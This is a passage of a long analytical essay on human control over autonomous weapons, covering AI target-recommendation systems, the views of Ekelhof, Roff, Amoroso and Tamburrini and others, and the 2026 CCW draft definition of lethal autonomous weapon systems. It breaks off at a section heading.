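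The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is therefore about both what the software did and how officers used it, and only records of individual decisions could settle the second question.

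If the officers' figures are right, checking the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person, and about 3,700 of the names would have been errors. A longer check might not have caught them. Suppose a program scores a man as a likely militant because of his phone contacts, and the analyst's file contains the same contacts. However carefully she reads it, she is repeating the program's calculation, so she needs a separate source, such as a person who knows him.

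The officers also said that the number of names depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a militant. Lowering such a threshold can add thousands of people to a list without anyone approving an attack. Whoever lowers it may have more influence over who dies than any analyst who approves a name, but the supervision categories leave that person out.

Less is established about the 2026 war with Iran. Small Wars Journal refers to AI-assisted targeting as already in use there. It also describes American concepts of operation, under which software may help to detect, identify or prioritise targets while a human keeps authority over the final decision. This account of how the process should work doesn't show how long officers spent on each recommendation or how many they rejected, so it can't support or refute a charge like the one about Lavender.

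Defenders of the categories can reasonably reply that commanders have always chosen from lists that other people prepared, and that a general is still in the loop when his staff wrote the list. On this view, Habsora and Lavender are decision-support systems, a weapon that waits for approval is correctly classed as in-the-loop, and Sharkey's finer scale already separates choosing among suggestions from approving a single one.

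The reply is right that these systems are not autonomous weapons, but the comparison with a staff is weaker than it looks. A general can ask an officer why a name is on the list and hold him responsible for the answer, whereas UNIDIR considers it almost impossible to trace how a large neural network reached its output. A staff that compiles files by hand also limits how many names reach the general in a day. Software removes that limit, so the general gives each name less thought even though the formal approval step is unchanged.

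### When the important decision came earlier

The officer who lowers the threshold for a target list shapes an attack long before anyone releases a weapon. Merel Ekelhof, who spoke with more than 50 practitioners for her research on targeting, argues that this is normal. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's official position, she follows an F-16 pilot through a planned mission.

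The target is a military compound. Before take-off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have identified it, estimated the civilian harm, chosen the bombs and set the aim point. The pilot receives the results in a target package. The bombs are JDAMs, which use satellite signals to steer to coordinates. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so she will probably never see the compound. She flies to the zone from which a bomb can reach it, the computer suggests when to release, and she presses the switch. If the risk to civilians is low, she may be free to do this without asking for permission in flight. She never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

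This pilot is in the loop by the default test, because no bomb falls unless she presses the switch. Yet she resembles the person in Article 36's example who fires whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof accepts that one could argue against this comparison, since the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it. But she thinks the question is mistaken. Discussions of meaningful human control tend to focus on one ultimate decision, usually the pull of the trigger. In practice, many people make critical decisions at different points, sometimes before anyone has picked a weapon. Ekelhof calls this distributed control, and wants states to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its targeting.

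Ekelhof's example, a planned attack on a fixed target, suits her argument. When targets are unexpected, planners have less time and the crew may have to judge more for itself. But Ekelhof reports that crews on these missions may also receive as little information as possible, and sometimes do not know what type of target they are attacking. In both cases, the pilot's presence in the cockpit does not show how much the pilot decided.

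A person with current information is still needed at the end of the process, even when the analysis covers the whole organisation or, as in some proposals, the weapon's entire life cycle. If families take shelter in the compound after the planners have finished, only someone involved late in the process can call off the attack. The supervision categories identify whether such a person exists. In Ekelhof's example one does, but because of cloud and rain she would learn of a reason to hold back only if someone warned her by radio.

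Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons who has worked with Article 36, objects to the idea of keeping a human in the loop for nearly the opposite reason. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, quotes her as saying that this idea may be "hindering our ability to think about what's wrong with autonomous systems". She refers to what the British Ministry of Defence calls the Empty Hangar Problem, in which someone walks into a hangar and finds that the aircraft has gone to war by itself. Nobody expects this to happen. Her point, like Article 36's complaint about the British pledge, is that some human is always involved, and anyone satisfied by that can set aside the difficulties autonomy causes.

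Roff surveyed 284 weapon systems built by major manufacturers in five leading arms-exporting countries and coded each for about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, target identification and firing. Most "smart" weapons could move and home in on targets by themselves, but few if any could set goals or plan. She expected newer systems to be given more tasks, and vaguer ones. A human could order a weapon to destroy a particular radar or to clear a valley of enemy vehicles, but the second, vaguer order leaves far more for the weapon to decide.

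Ekelhof thinks that looking only at the operator's loop misses most of the places where people exercise control. Roff objects to looking wider because a large enough loop contains a person in every case. The Dutch government's 2017 position, for example, relied on "meaningful human control in the wider loop", which covers programming the target criteria, choosing the weapon, planning the attack and assessing the damage. UNIDIR replied that the Dutch paper did not describe which tasks belong to the narrow loop, and that the technology does not guarantee that people will keep making the decisions in the wider one.

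A claim that a human is in the loop should specify which loop. A Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men on 6 July 2026, shows why. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe that the drones were fully autonomous. They think an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and software then picks the final target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it has been trained to recognise.

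| Decision | F-16 with JDAMs | Drone at Zaporizhzhia, as investigators reconstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Which place to attack | Planners and a commander | A person, before launch |
| Which object to hit there | Planners and a commander | Software |
| When to strike | The pilot, at a moment a computer suggests | Software |
| Steering to the point of impact | Software | Software |

Nobody supervised the drone's choice of object, so the humans were out of the loop in the ordinary sense. That label directs attention to the software, but if the reconstruction is correct, a person had already chosen to send an explosive drone to a petrol station, where civilians were likely to be. An operator who could only choose between a propane tank and a fuel pump would probably not have saved anyone. She would have needed to be able to reject the petrol station as a target.

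### When no single component is the weapon

The cases so far have involved a recognisable weapon, even when its category was unclear, but militaries increasingly assemble attacks from parts that do different jobs. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian crews turn the same small drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping its components, and how companies develop guidance software as a separate product for many kinds of drone. 24 Канал reports that crews can fit one such product, the TFL-1 module, to various drone models, which then complete an attack after the operator marks a target.

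A simple network of three components shows the difficulty:

| Component | What it does | Can it select a target? | Can it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout drone | Films vehicles and reports their positions | No | No |
| Software on a server | Identifies the vehicles and ranks them | Yes | No |
| Strike drone with a guidance module | Flies to whatever target it receives and hits it | No | Yes |

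An officer who has to send each target from the server to the strike drone is in the loop. If someone changes a setting so that the server sends the top-ranked vehicle automatically, the network selects and attacks targets without her, although none of the three components has changed. An inspector who examined them separately would find an unarmed camera, a decision aid and a guided munition, and would have no reason to call any of them an autonomous weapon.

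UNIDIR describes this as a possible loophole for "systems of systems", meaning arrangements whose parts can each work alone. It adds that the whole may behave in ways that nobody could predict from the parts. For example, six small drones might each follow the rule that it should attack the best match that no other drone has taken. With six tanks in a field, each drone hits a tank. With only five, the sixth drone attacks the next-best match, which may be a tractor. The harm comes from how the drones interact, since each one follows its rule correctly.

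The natural answer is to classify the scout, the server and the strike drone together as one weapon system. UNIDIR's description of a weapon system supports this, because it includes the weapons together with the equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. Classifying them together makes it possible again to say whether a human must approve each attack. CSIS follows similar reasoning in wanting the Pentagon's directive to cover software that directs other weapons.

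This closes the loophole in theory, but someone then has to decide where the system ends. The scout may depend on a satellite, and the server may use intelligence from another country. A commander can also connect the parts one day and disconnect them the next, so the system that lawyers reviewed may not exist by the time of the attack. If the system includes "personnel", testing it also means testing people.

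### Testing a system that includes people

UNIDIR warned that a system becomes harder to test once a human counts as part of it. If a system gets through 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions. A computer can run 300 simulated trials of targeting software overnight. But if testers want the same confidence in the software and its operator together, for each combination of five operators, three levels of workload, and day and night shifts, they need 9,000 trials across 30 combinations. At two minutes each, the trials would take 300 hours. The operators would also improve with practice, so the later trials would no longer measure the same thing as the earlier ones.

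Testers can reduce the burden by sampling fewer combinations, but their tests, like the experiments on automation bias, cannot easily reproduce the surprise of a real attack.

Verification is even harder for outsiders because, as with the Kargu-2, they have to find out what the operators did. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it difficult to check whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* recounts that journalists tried to find out what part artificial intelligence plays in the decision to strike by the Hornet, a weapon in regular use, but the manufacturer declined to discuss the piloting system.

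Inspectors can sometimes tell from a weapon's hardware that no human supervised it, but they can seldom confirm that someone did. The drones that investigators examined at Zaporizhzhia had cameras and a minicomputer but no antenna for contact with an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so experts could also read its code and stored terrain images. A drone with no means of communication cannot have had a supervisor after launch. Finding an antenna would have proved much less, since a link may be broken, switched off or connected to somebody who is not watching.

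### Poor definitions can still be good descriptions

Officials must be able to apply a legal definition before anyone uses the weapon, outsiders must be able to check it, and a manufacturer should not be able to escape it by dividing one product into three. A description need not meet these requirements. Tiredness, for example, would not work as a legal limit for lorry drivers because a police officer cannot measure it at the roadside, so many countries limit driving hours instead. But "tired" still describes a driver accurately, and it may explain why he crashed.

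Link loss and connected components make the supervision categories unreliable mainly as definitions, which have to classify a weapon before it is used. A reviewer classifying a drone before its first flight does not know whether its link will hold, and cannot categorize the parts of a network if their category depends on how someone later connects them. After an attack, the same terms can be precise. An investigator might report that the operator chose the tank, that the link failed 18 seconds before impact and that nobody could have stopped the drone after that. This is a useful account of human control, even though no treaty could have classified the drone that way in advance.

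Target-recommendation software has the opposite problem. A treaty on autonomous weapons can sensibly leave out a program that only proposes targets, and the default test gives a clear result because no attack happens without approval. But the label "in the loop" gives almost no information about who decided if an officer had 20 seconds and no independent information. Similarly, the label accurately describes the role of Ekelhof's pilot in releasing the bomb, but not how the compound was chosen.

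Negotiators could decide not to base a treaty's limits on supervision categories and still require armies to record, for each attack, who chose the target, what that person knew, and how late someone could have called off the attack.

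## What makes human control meaningful

A record of an attack can show how people controlled it, but judging whether that control was good enough requires a standard. Several writers have proposed standards made up of conditions that control must meet, whether the human is in, on or out of the loop.

*Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper by Hepworth and colleagues, draws on earlier reviews to list four conditions that existing definitions share. First, operators have training and experience, and the system gives them clear, reliable information. Second, they have a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Third, the system behaves predictably in extensive tests. Fourth, an accountability framework covers the system from design to decommissioning. The third condition applies to the machine, the fourth to people and their organisation, and the first two to both, since an abort button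 is little use to an operator who cannot understand the display. Article 36's 2013 outline required adequate information, a positive act and accountability, and placed all three conditions on people.

An army could meet every condition on such a list without the conditions working together. For example, its operators might be very well trained to spot ambulances but have a weapon whose display shows only dots. Two philosophers have tried to state what the conditions should achieve together.

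### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition, which applies mainly to the machine, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons call for something else. The tracing condition, which applies to people, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand it and be able to answer for what it does.

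In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) explains that on this account people can give up some direct operation of a system and still control it overall. Making the system more autonomous may sometimes even give them more control. For instance, a bomb that corrects its own fall is more likely to hit the target the crew chose than one that drifts with the wind. Umbrello thinks lines of accountability are clearer when a human stays in the loop, but neither of the account's conditions requires this.

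Suppose the commander of the base with the drone gun leaves it running overnight with nobody at the console. She wants it to destroy explosive drones and spare everything else. Engineers have set it to fire only at small, low-flying objects over land that the base has closed to civilians, and to hold fire if an object transmits a friendly code. When a drone carrying medical supplies transmits the code, the gun holds fire, as her reasons require. She has trained with the gun, knows how often it mistakes a bird for a drone and has signed for its use. The gun meets both conditions without supervision, at least in the situations that she and the engineers foresaw.

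The person in Article 36's example, who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, meets neither the tracking nor the tracing condition. He may want to spare civilians, but he presses the button even if the light comes on for an ambulance, so his reasons make no difference. He also cannot answer for the result, because he does not know what makes the light come on. The designer of the light might know, and then the attack would meet the tracing condition but still fail the tracking one. An operator who gives the decision more thought can fail too. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado meant to hit a missile, but a wrong symbol led them to fire on a friendly aircraft.

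Neither condition comes with a threshold, so it is unclear how many situations a system must handle correctly before it counts as tracking anyone's reasons. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has offered a related but stricter test, under which a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur otherwise. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that she must then be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. She can be fairly confident about a gun above closed ground. She has much less reason to be confident about the Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, because the enemy may move a radar from an empty field to a site beside a school during that time. A commander's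 control can therefore vary with where she uses a weapon, even if her understanding of the weapon stays the same.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its use

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, turned this dependence on place and time into practical measures. Their report came out of a joint project of SIPRI and the Red Cross, though the conclusions are the authors' own. They argue that users, who cannot know exactly what an AWS will strike, where or when, need reasonable certainty about its effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack. Three kinds of limit can help:

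| Limit on | Examples | Who or what must meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's parameters | Types of target, area, duration, size of the effect, automatic shutdown | The machine, as people have set it |
| The environment of use | Exclusion zones, fences, warnings | The people who secure the area |
| Human–machine interaction | Supervision, a veto, a way to deactivate the weapon, training | Both |

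Experts at the project's 2019 workshop disagreed about why users need such limits. Some saw them as a response to technical shortcomings that better weapons might overcome. Others thought IHL requires people to make certain judgements however good the weapon is. Both groups accepted all three kinds of limit as a minimum, so governments could start writing rules without settling that disagreement.

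The limits differ in how well they work. Armies fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but this did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Live supervision needs many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, plus a safety officer. Six drones with one weapon each would need 13 people, and an enemy who jammed the link could leave all of them unable to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues expect armies to rely more on the other kinds of limit where one kind is weak.

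### A smaller area, a shorter time and a narrower target

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. An armed drone hunts for tanks and attacks anything that fits its target profile. In this district, civilian vehicles that fit the profile, such as large tractors, turn up at a rate of one per 20 square kilometres per hour. The expected number of them during a mission is:

civilian vehicles that fit = area × time × rate

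If the drone searches 20 square kilometres for two hours, it will encounter an average of two objects that it would wrongly attack. A supervisor who recognises nine out of ten of these and calls off the attacks reduces wrongful strikes to an average of one every five missions. If jamming cuts her off from the drone, the average rises to two per mission.

Planners who expect jamming could shrink the area to 4 square kilometres and the time to 30 minutes, which would reduce the expected number of civilian vehicles to 0.1. They could also narrow the profile so that only half of those vehicles still fit it.

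| | Supervised | Same mission, jammed | Tighter limits, no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 20 km² | 20 km² | 4 km² |
| Time | 2 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Civilian vehicles that fit the profile | 2 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Share that a supervisor stops | 90% | None | None |
| Expected wrongful strikes | 0.2 | 2 | 0.05 |

By this measure, the unsupervised mission is four times safer than the supervised one. But the result depends on the rate at which civilian vehicles appear, which the planners estimated before launch. If nearby fighting sends families through the area on tractors and the rate rises to two per square kilometre per hour, the unsupervised mission will strike two civilian vehicles on average. A supervisor could have seen the tractors and stopped the attack.

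Other failures would not appear in the table. A tank whose crew is surrendering still has the shape and heat of a tank, and if a tank is parked beside a clinic, the drone has no means of assessing the harm to patients. Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, because everything in the area that fits the profile is in danger from then on. The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful therefore applies for the whole 30 minutes, although nobody can fulfil it during that time. A person can also decide not to shoot when the law would allow it, whereas the drone attacks whatever fits its target profile.

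Boulanin and colleagues hold that technical limits cannot replace the judgements that international humanitarian law requires people to make, and that supervision seems necessary "in all but the most static and predictable" settings. They would accept unsupervised attacks on objects only in narrow circumstances. They think users would probably always need to supervise the weapon or approve each attack when the targets are people, because a person's status can change at any moment.

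### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini would not leave this balancing to each army. Their scheme starts from three roles that they think people must always keep. As a "fail-safe actor", a person stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a person remains someone a court could hold criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", a person, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

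One argument for keeping a human as a fail-safe applies even if machines come to match soldiers' average performance. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into classifying a school bus as an ostrich, a mistake no soldier would make. Because people and machines err in different ways, a person can catch some errors that even a machine with an excellent overall record would make.

The moral role of human control is more controversial. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a robot attacking a combatant shows no more disrespect than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this view reduces the decision to take or spare a life to checking whether the target is legitimate. Their reply will persuade only those who already think that the way someone decides to kill can wrong the victim, even when the killing is lawful.

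People fill these roles, but the roles also impose requirements on the weapon. In their 2019 report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that weapons must present information in a form people can understand and explain why they propose a target. They acknowledged that deep neural networks mostly could not do this, and concluded that a weapon that fails these requirements is incompatible with meaningful control.

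The scheme uses the five levels of supervisory control that the two adapted from Sharkey. By default, a person must choose each target, either unaided (level 1) or from a program's suggestions (level 2). States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses:

- **Level 3, approving a target that the program selected:** planned attacks on targets that people chose earlier, and attacks on people or occupied vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.
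- **Level 4, supervising with a veto:** weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming missiles.
- **Level 5, no further involvement:** ruled out, unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target is reliably traceable to a person.

The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm counts in favour of the stricter levels.

The unsupervised tank-hunting drone would probably fail under this scheme, despite its low error rate. Tanks have crews, so a person would have to approve each attack, even in an empty desert. Restricting the drone to a box of 4 square kilometres for half an hour would probably not qualify it for the level 5 exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider a similar weapon, the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator marks out. They call it a borderline case but would not make an exception for it,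 because the missile selects which vehicle to hit. By contrast, they place a salvo fired at one specific line of tanks at level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

They add that an early version of the Brimstone missile, which could only work autonomously, did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick targets with a laser. This shows that a military can have doubts about even limited autonomy, though one campaign's rules are weak evidence of what the same force would accept at sea.

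A strict default forbids whatever states have not agreed to allow, so an army cannot exploit gaps in the rules. But exceptions require consensus, so if the default came into force first, a single government could delay approval for ship defences that navies have used for decades. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the prospect of exceptions for the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome would make a treaty easier for military powers to accept. That seems plausible only if negotiators write those exceptions into the treaty from the start.

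### Control over the life of a weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the Dutch "wider loop" of control through planning. They think it may work for targets that people have mapped in advance but leaves a weapon unrestrained while it searches for new ones. Others believe the wider view is right and the debate focuses too much on the operator.

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law and artificial intelligence, makes this case for the Modern War Institute at West Point. She imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone requests permission to strike, but with one second left it fires while the operator is still deliberating, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco argues that the public would wrongly focus on the operator, even though developers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour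 and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas.

Her example is persuasive because the operator could hardly have done better in the time available. The drone's designers made the request for permission a formality by having it fire if it received no answer. A drone that held fire by default would have spared six people. Design can also influence judgement more subtly. Trabucco notes that an operator may react differently to a display that reports a 95% probability of an enemy than to one that emphasises the 5% chance of a mistake. If the wording can determine whether someone fires on the same facts, the attack does not track the operator's reasons very well.

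Umbrello combines Ekelhof's account of military planning with the tracking and tracing conditions, which he applies to design. He concludes that full autonomy is not a problem, because a weapon always operates within plans and designs that people made. This conclusion goes too far, because a plan can confine a Harpy to one valley but cannot stop the enemy from moving a radar next to a school there.

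Boulanin and colleagues agree that people can build in control at every phase, from the first study of a weapon to the assessment after an attack, but object to treating the phases as equally important. They argue that earlier decisions cannot substitute for control at the point of use, where someone has to judge a specific attack. Trabucco does not claim that control at the various stages adds up to meaningful control. Her approach identifies more people who could prevent a bad attack, but does not specify how much control is enough.

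### Software as a form of human control

McFarland argues in a post on the ICRC's blog, which does not speak for the organisation, that an autonomous weapon never leaves human control because its designers exercise control through software. They define the process by which the weapon selects a target, even if the weapon learns. On this view, an army that uses an AWS replaces a decision that someone makes during the attack with a process that someone specified earlier, rather than handing a human decision to a machine. The commander still decides to attack, although her decision may be more like setting a policy than choosing a target.

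McFarland infers that control is meaningful if it ensures that the operation follows the commander's intent and meets every legal and ethical constraint. This may require close human involvement in one attack and none in another. He accepts that human dignity or public conscience might justify a minimum human role, but thinks states should make this a requirement separate from control.

The claim about software is correct, but it does little to establish meaningful control, because people design landmines too. McFarland's test for meaningful control is more important. He would allow autonomy only where someone can show that the weapon will stay within the constraints. This demanding requirement is close to the tracking condition.

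Readers of the post objected that programmers cannot control what a weapon will learn later. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify the result, which left open the question of legal reviews. Another reader doubted that choosing a software architecture amounts to judging that a particular object is a military objective. This objection is harder to answer, and it applies even to software that never learns. A programmer can specify what a tank looks like, but cannot know years in advance that a particular crew will surrender. McFarland can say that the commander is responsible for that judgement when she activates the weapon. But whether she can make it at that point depends on how far and how long the weapon will search, so his argument does not remove the need for limits on area and time.

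### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace "control" with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander states a mission's purpose and the acceptable risks, then lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that continuous control slows a force down, depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and does not match the way armies assign responsibility.

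This disagreement is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not require such an operator, and a machine that reliably followed its commander's intent would largely meet their tracking condition.

*Meaningful Human Command* describes a fictional rescue in which a commander tells an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly concealed route, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour on its own, and the commander approves when he hears of it.

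Most people would want the vehicle to behave this way, because the soldier needs surgery and the detour endangers few others. A weapon that lost its link and went 7% beyond its permitted area in pursuit of a tank would also serve the commander's purpose, but his later approval could not undo a strike on a farmhouse. For command to work with weapons, some limits must hold even when breaking them would help the mission. A human subordinate can also recognise an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and rely on the commander's confidence in a system that others have tested and certified.

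Kate Devitt had already used the phrase differently in a 2023 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. She bases her approach on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would similarly write an "advance control directive" before deployment, after studying the system in exercises and simulations. Engineers could slow down a simulation of a fast cyber defence and speed up one of a months-long undersea patrol so that people could follow the machine's decisions.

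The directive is a practical way to give commanders the understanding that the tracing condition requires, without requiring them to supervise at speeds they cannot match. The medical comparison is weaker on consent, because a patient authorises treatment of her own body while a commander authorises harm to others. Devitt presents the directive as a method, does not specify what the law should permit, and leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough for it.

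### When many people share control

Dividing control among designers, planners and operators creates what Trabucco calls the "many hands problem". Suppose a weapon destroys a bus. The engineer knew the weapon's error rate but not where the army would use it. The planner knew the area but had not seen the test results. The commander relied on both of them, and the operator had four seconds to decide. Each can truthfully say that someone else had information they lacked. Boulanin and colleagues warn that distributed control may weaken moral responsibility, and that an AWS can make users feel less responsible for the consequences.

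Hepworth and colleagues argue that a weapon's deployment always results from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Burri argues more specifically that a conscientious commander deploys an autonomous weapon only where she has sufficient grounds to think its attacks will be permissible. If she deploys it without such grounds, she is responsible for the harm.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that people are behind every attack, but they worry that a commander who could not have foreseen a bizarre software error may have lacked the intent or knowledge that criminal law generally requires. Others involved can point to their small roles or to the difficulty of testing for every situation. State compensation would help the victims, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that it cannot replace a criminal trial, which condemns what an individual has done.

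Burri's answer works when a commander ignores a known risk, but not when everyone acted reasonably on partial information. The tracing condition could prevent the second case, because it requires at least one person to understand the weapon well enough to take responsibility for its use. An officer named as responsible on a form would meet the condition only if she had the engineer's error rates and the planner's map before activating the weapon, and the authority to refuse.

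## How the 2026 Geneva text combines the approaches

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a report that defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) and, in separate paragraphs, calls for human control over it. The group works by consensus, so the wording had to be acceptable to both Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, and Austria, which wants a treaty. Since its second session of 2024, the group had worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks.

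The report lists elements that a future instrument could contain and is not itself a treaty. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair called paragraph 25, which contains the definition, a "working characterization".

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the agreed wording. It has four parts, which come from different approaches:

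| Phrase | What it describes | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | What the weapon consists of | System-centric, but only loosely |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Tasks the weapon can perform | Task-based |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | The effect of an attack | None of the three |
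| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | The part a person plays | Human-centric |

The definition depends mainly on the weapon's tasks, which closely match the Red Cross's critical functions. The first phrase concerns the weapon's parts, regardless of how advanced they are. A weapon does not have to learn, adapt or understand an order to qualify, so the Harpy and the V2U both count. The definition includes neither the old British test nor China's requirement that the weapon expand its own abilities. China still welcomed the report at a meeting later that month, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparations for the conference.

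The human-centric phrase concerns what the weapon can do without a person, whether or not a person is watching. A Phalanx in automatic mode qualifies even with an attentive supervisor, because it can act without one. Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair stated for the record that it depends on a system's capability, not the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function.

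A sub-paragraph then gives the human role more weight. Under its first sentence, a weapon still counts as a LAWS if people set only the kinds or characteristics of the targets it may attack. The second sentence excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair's example was a particular formation that those people have identified. This distinction is very close to the one in Directive 3000.09 between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

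Applied to weapons discussed earlier, the paragraph seems to give these results:

| Weapon and use | Within paragraph 25? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | It picks out each incoming object itself |
| Harpy searching an area for radars | Yes | People choose only the type of target |
| Homing missile fired at a tank formation the crew selected | No | People determined the specific group |
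| Software that only recommends targets | No | It does not engage anything |

The third result matches the Pentagon's classification of such missiles, not the one the Red Cross's definition might give.

Weapons with more than one mode are harder to classify. For example, the drone gun might have an automatic setting that the operator has switched off so that she can choose each drone herself. The gun can still attack without her, which fits the definition of a LAWS, but she determines each specific target, which fits the exclusion. The chair wanted delegates to read the paragraph and its sub-paragraphs as a single package, so the exclusion probably applies for as long as she uses the gun this way. If so, whether the gun is a LAWS depends on how it is being used at the time. An inspector would have the same difficulty here as with the supervision categories.

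### "Identify", "functionally" and "operator"

Some participants objected when the chair restored "identify" alongside "select" and "engage" in December 2025. Adding a task to a list joined by "and" normally narrows a definition, because a weapon must perform every task to qualify. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people usually give an autonomous weapon a category of target and the weapon finds an instance of it, so identification combines human and machine work even in a truly autonomous weapon. On a strict reading, an engineer who loads the profile of a tank has helped to identify every tank the weapon later attacks, so the weapon would fall outside the definition.

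The chair's remedy was a rule that setting target parameters does not exclude a weapon from the definition. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few observers still thought this inadequate in January. Sari would focus less on the word "and" and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. That would make the definition more human-centric and probably more accurate, but diplomats would have to describe a division of work that differs from one weapon to the next.

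South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", but the agreed text leaves out "positively". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, records South Africa's reasoning that the word would add certainty and help with accountability. It might have done so in a rule about how to use weapons, but in a definition it could have had the opposite effect, because a weapon too crude to identify anything positively would have fallen outside the rules.

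The dispute over "functionally" concerned which equipment belongs to the weapon. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Sari takes this to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, since the battery can fire without the data. The United States objected to "functionally". It wanted the text to make clear that the system as a whole, not each component, identifies, selects and engages targets.

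The final text replaced the earlier wording with "operating together". The chair thought the meaning was the same, but EJIL: Talk! argues that the new words cover looser arrangements, such as a network in which the sensor that finds the target and the weapon that strikes it change from one attack to the next. This broader reading would help close the "systems of systems" loophole, since a linked scout, server and strike drone plainly operate together.

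The drawback is that it is no longer clear what counts as part of the weapon. If a component counts because it can contribute to an attack, states might have to carry out legal reviews of satellites or software that would not normally be called weapons. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this. SIPRI noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI decision-support systems. The 2026 text should still exclude software that only advises an officer, but perhaps not the same software once it sends targets directly to a drone.

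The choice between "user" and "operator" attracted less argument, though it also affects which weapons the text covers. In December the chair replaced "user" with "operator". A "user" might be the commander who ordered the mission as well as the person at the console. To count as a LAWS, a weapon must be able to attack without this person's intervention, so the broader term makes it easier to argue that somebody intervened and that the weapon is not autonomous. "Operator" limits that argument to interventions by people close to the weapon.

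The final phrase, "a human being operating the system", keeps that focus. The United States had asked for "human being" largely because it considered "human" awkward as a noun. The December draft had specified no intervention "in the execution of these tasks", and the loss of that phrase is more significant. Without it, the main sentence does not establish when an intervention counts. Someone could claim that switching the gun on is enough, although the sub-paragraph on target parameters makes that claim hard to defend.

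### How much "lethal" leaves out

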